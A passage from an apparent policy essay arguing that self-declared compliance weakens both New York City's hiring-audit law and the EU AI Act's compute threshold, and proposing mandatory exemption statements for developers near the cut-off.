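Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study could not establish whether the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that thinks a recruiter's opinion counts for more than the software's score can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be 100% if only those 18 used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing audit is not evidence of either compliance or violation.

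The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies in which the agency had found one.

A compute cut-off leaves a company less room for interpretation than "substantially assist" does, and there are far fewer frontier AI companies to watch than employers in New York. But the rules for counting compute still leave some room, and outsiders can't reliably check the result. Epoch AI placed 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and found another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Its compute estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the 25 models with published figures, 12 were within that factor of the cut-off, although Epoch AI had calculated compute more directly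 for some of them.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter about the same weakness from three European nonprofit groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter points out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

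A cheaper first step would be to require any developer that claims to be exempt, and whose largest training run exceeded a tenth of the cut-off, to file a one-page statement giving the run's total and how it was counted. The regulator would then know whom to check, and a company that deliberately miscounted would have made a false statement rather than just stayed silent.

An AND rule needs such a statement most, because each added condition gives a company another reason to conclude privately that it is exempt. Article 52 partly meets this need, since a developer above 10^25 that wants an exemption has to argue for it to the Commission. But a developer that calculates 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to tell the Commission anything. The Commission can designate a model it was never notified about, but only after finding out that the model exists.
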